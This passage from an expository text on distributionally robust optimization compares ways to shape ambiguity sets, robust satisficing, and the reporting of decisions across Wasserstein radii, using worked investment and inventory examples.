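One remedy is to charge the adversary different prices for different changes. Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, do this for models such as those that predict homelessness from surveys. A new wording of a question can change people's answers while their housing status stays the same, so the adversary may change answers but not outcomes. For each numerical feature, an expert gives a range ±u and a probability ρ that the shift will stay within it. Moving the feature by one unit then costs the adversary

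$$\frac{-\log(1-\rho)}{u}.$$

Suppose the expert is 90% sure that one answer will move by no more than 2 and another by no more than 0.1. Each unit of movement then uses 1.15 of the radius for the first answer and 23 for the second. The radius is −log θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and smaller values mean more robustness. With θ = 0.1, the radius is about 2.3, so the adversary can move the first answer by 2 on average, move the second by 0.1 on average, or divide the 2.3 between them.

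The expert's estimates determine the shape of the ambiguity set, but someone still has to choose θ. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the models performed well under shift even when the estimates were imprecise.

An analyst can also rule out some shifts. In *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025), the ambiguity set contains only distributions within the radius that result from shifts the analyst regards as possible, such as giving certain kinds of site more weight. The decision then doesn't have to guard against implausible shifts, but a shift that the analyst wrongly ruled out can do harm at any radius. Zhou and colleagues make a related point about errors in a prediction model, that an ambiguity set with the wrong shape may need a large radius to contain the true distribution, which makes the decision too cautious.

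The user can also name particular events. Fonseca and Junca (2025), in *Scenario-based Regularization*, add a penalty to the average cost based on adverse scenarios ζ₁, …, ζ_m, such as past financial crises:

$$\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m r_j\,\|\nabla_\xi h(x,\zeta_j)\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The gradient measures how fast the cost changes with ξ in scenario j, and r_j is the weight of that scenario. The penalty therefore discourages decisions whose costs are very sensitive to ξ in a crisis. Fonseca and Junca prove that the problem is equivalent to a form of Wasserstein robust optimization in which the ball depends on the decision. They report that including crisis data reduced a portfolio's tail risk on new data.

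For the investor's single project, naming scenarios would make no difference. Her loss changes at the rate x in every scenario, so the penalty is x times the square root of the total weight, and this square root acts as an ordinary radius. Scenarios matter when the loss is more sensitive in some of them than in others, as for a shop that loses 4 per missing unit but only 1 per unsold unit. A scenario with a demand of 150 then favours orders above 150. The user still has to choose the weights, and she can't list a crisis she has not imagined.

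### Fixing an acceptable cost instead

A radius is hard to explain to the people who bear the consequences. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, raise this objection and study an alternative that Long, Sim and Zhou proposed. In robust satisficing, the decision-maker states an acceptable average cost τ, often as a percentage above the lowest average cost on the data. She then picks the decision with the smallest k for which

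$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h(x,\xi)] \;\le\; \tau + k\,W(Q,\hat P_n)$$

holds for every distribution Q. The number k, called the fragility, limits how fast the expected cost can rise above τ as the distribution moves away from the data. There is no ball, so the limit applies to shifts of any size.

Suppose the investor's past returns average 10%. Without robustness, she invests $2 million and expects a profit of $100,000. If she would accept $91,000, robust satisficing selects the smallest investment with that expected profit, which is $1.4 million. Its fragility is $14,000 per percentage point, so a shift of 3 points leaves an expected profit of at least $49,000.

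She would also invest $1.4 million with ε = 3 points. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, for convex problems, the two methods have the same family of solutions, so setting an acceptable cost is largely another way to choose a radius. The cost is probably easier to discuss, because a client can say whether she would give up $9,000. But she can't determine from her data whether the protection is worth that much.

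The choice can still matter when many decisions tie at the same radius. In the one-point example, a tolerance of 1/3 gives x = 2/3, which is one of the tied solutions at ε = 1. The loss from this decision is 0 if ξ rises to 1.5 and 1/3 if ξ stays at 1.

Neither method was better throughout the simulations by Li and colleagues. When the two-product shop knew the size of the shift but not its direction, they set τ to the worst-case cost of the non-robust order. Robust satisficing then did worse overall than the non-robust order, and the gap widened as the shift grew. With ten stores and a known direction, it gave the lowest cost when the planner greatly underestimated the rise in demand. When the planner overestimated the rise, it could be worse than the non-robust plan, and if advance stock was also expensive, it was worse than using a ball. But across most guesses it had the lower 95th percentile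 of costs, so it may suit a planner who cares mainly about bad outcomes.

### Reporting the decision across radii

An analyst who has no good reason to choose a particular radius can instead report how the decision and its consequences change with ε, and leave the judgement about the shift to the decision-maker. The table shows this for the investor, with expected profits in thousands of dollars and no allowance for sampling error.

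| ε | Investment | Mean return stays at 10% | Falls by 3 points | Falls by 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.0 million | 100 | 40 | −20 |
| 3 points | $1.4 million | 91 | 49 | 7 |
| 6 points | $0.8 million | 64 | 40 | 16 |
| 10 points | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The $2 million investment loses money if the mean return falls by more than 5 points, and the $1.4 million investment is the better of the two if the mean falls by more than 1.5 points. These thresholds make the table easier to use because the investor may have a view on whether a fall of 1.5 points is likely, even if she has no view on the right radius.

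For a choice between two options, the analyst can report the smallest shift that would overturn the decision. For the factory, this is a Wasserstein distance of 1, which equals the spot market's advantage in the data. In general, the required distance is at least the difference in average cost divided by the maximum rate at which the cost difference changes with the uncertain quantity. The manager could report that the factory should buy on the spot market unless the mean price may rise by more than 1.

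This threshold is an estimate. With only four observed prices, the average has a standard error of about 1.3, so the contract may already be the better choice without any shift. The analyst should report this uncertainty along with the threshold.

The decision can also stop being best before the shift reaches the radius at which the robust solution changes. In the one-point example, the robust solution stays the same until ε = 1, but any rise in ξ makes some other decision better. For the factory, the robust choice and the better choice both change at a distance of 1.

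### When a safe radius makes the decision useless

Suppose returns in one past region fell by 10 points, and the investor wants a radius that covers another fall of that size. At ε = 10 she invests nothing. Her certificate is valid, but she gives up the $100,000 she would expect to earn if nothing changed.

If she couldn't survive the loss, investing nothing may be right. If she cares about average profit and can estimate how likely the fall is, the worst case is the wrong criterion. With a 5% chance of a 10-point fall and no change otherwise, the expected mean return is 9.5%, and the best investment is $1.9 million, which corresponds to ε = 0.5 points. For her loss function, the radius that maximises expected profit equals the expected fall.

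She may not be able to estimate that probability, but she can start with a small trial. The average return from 25 projects in the new region has a standard error of 4 points, so she would usually detect a fall of 10 points before committing the full amount.
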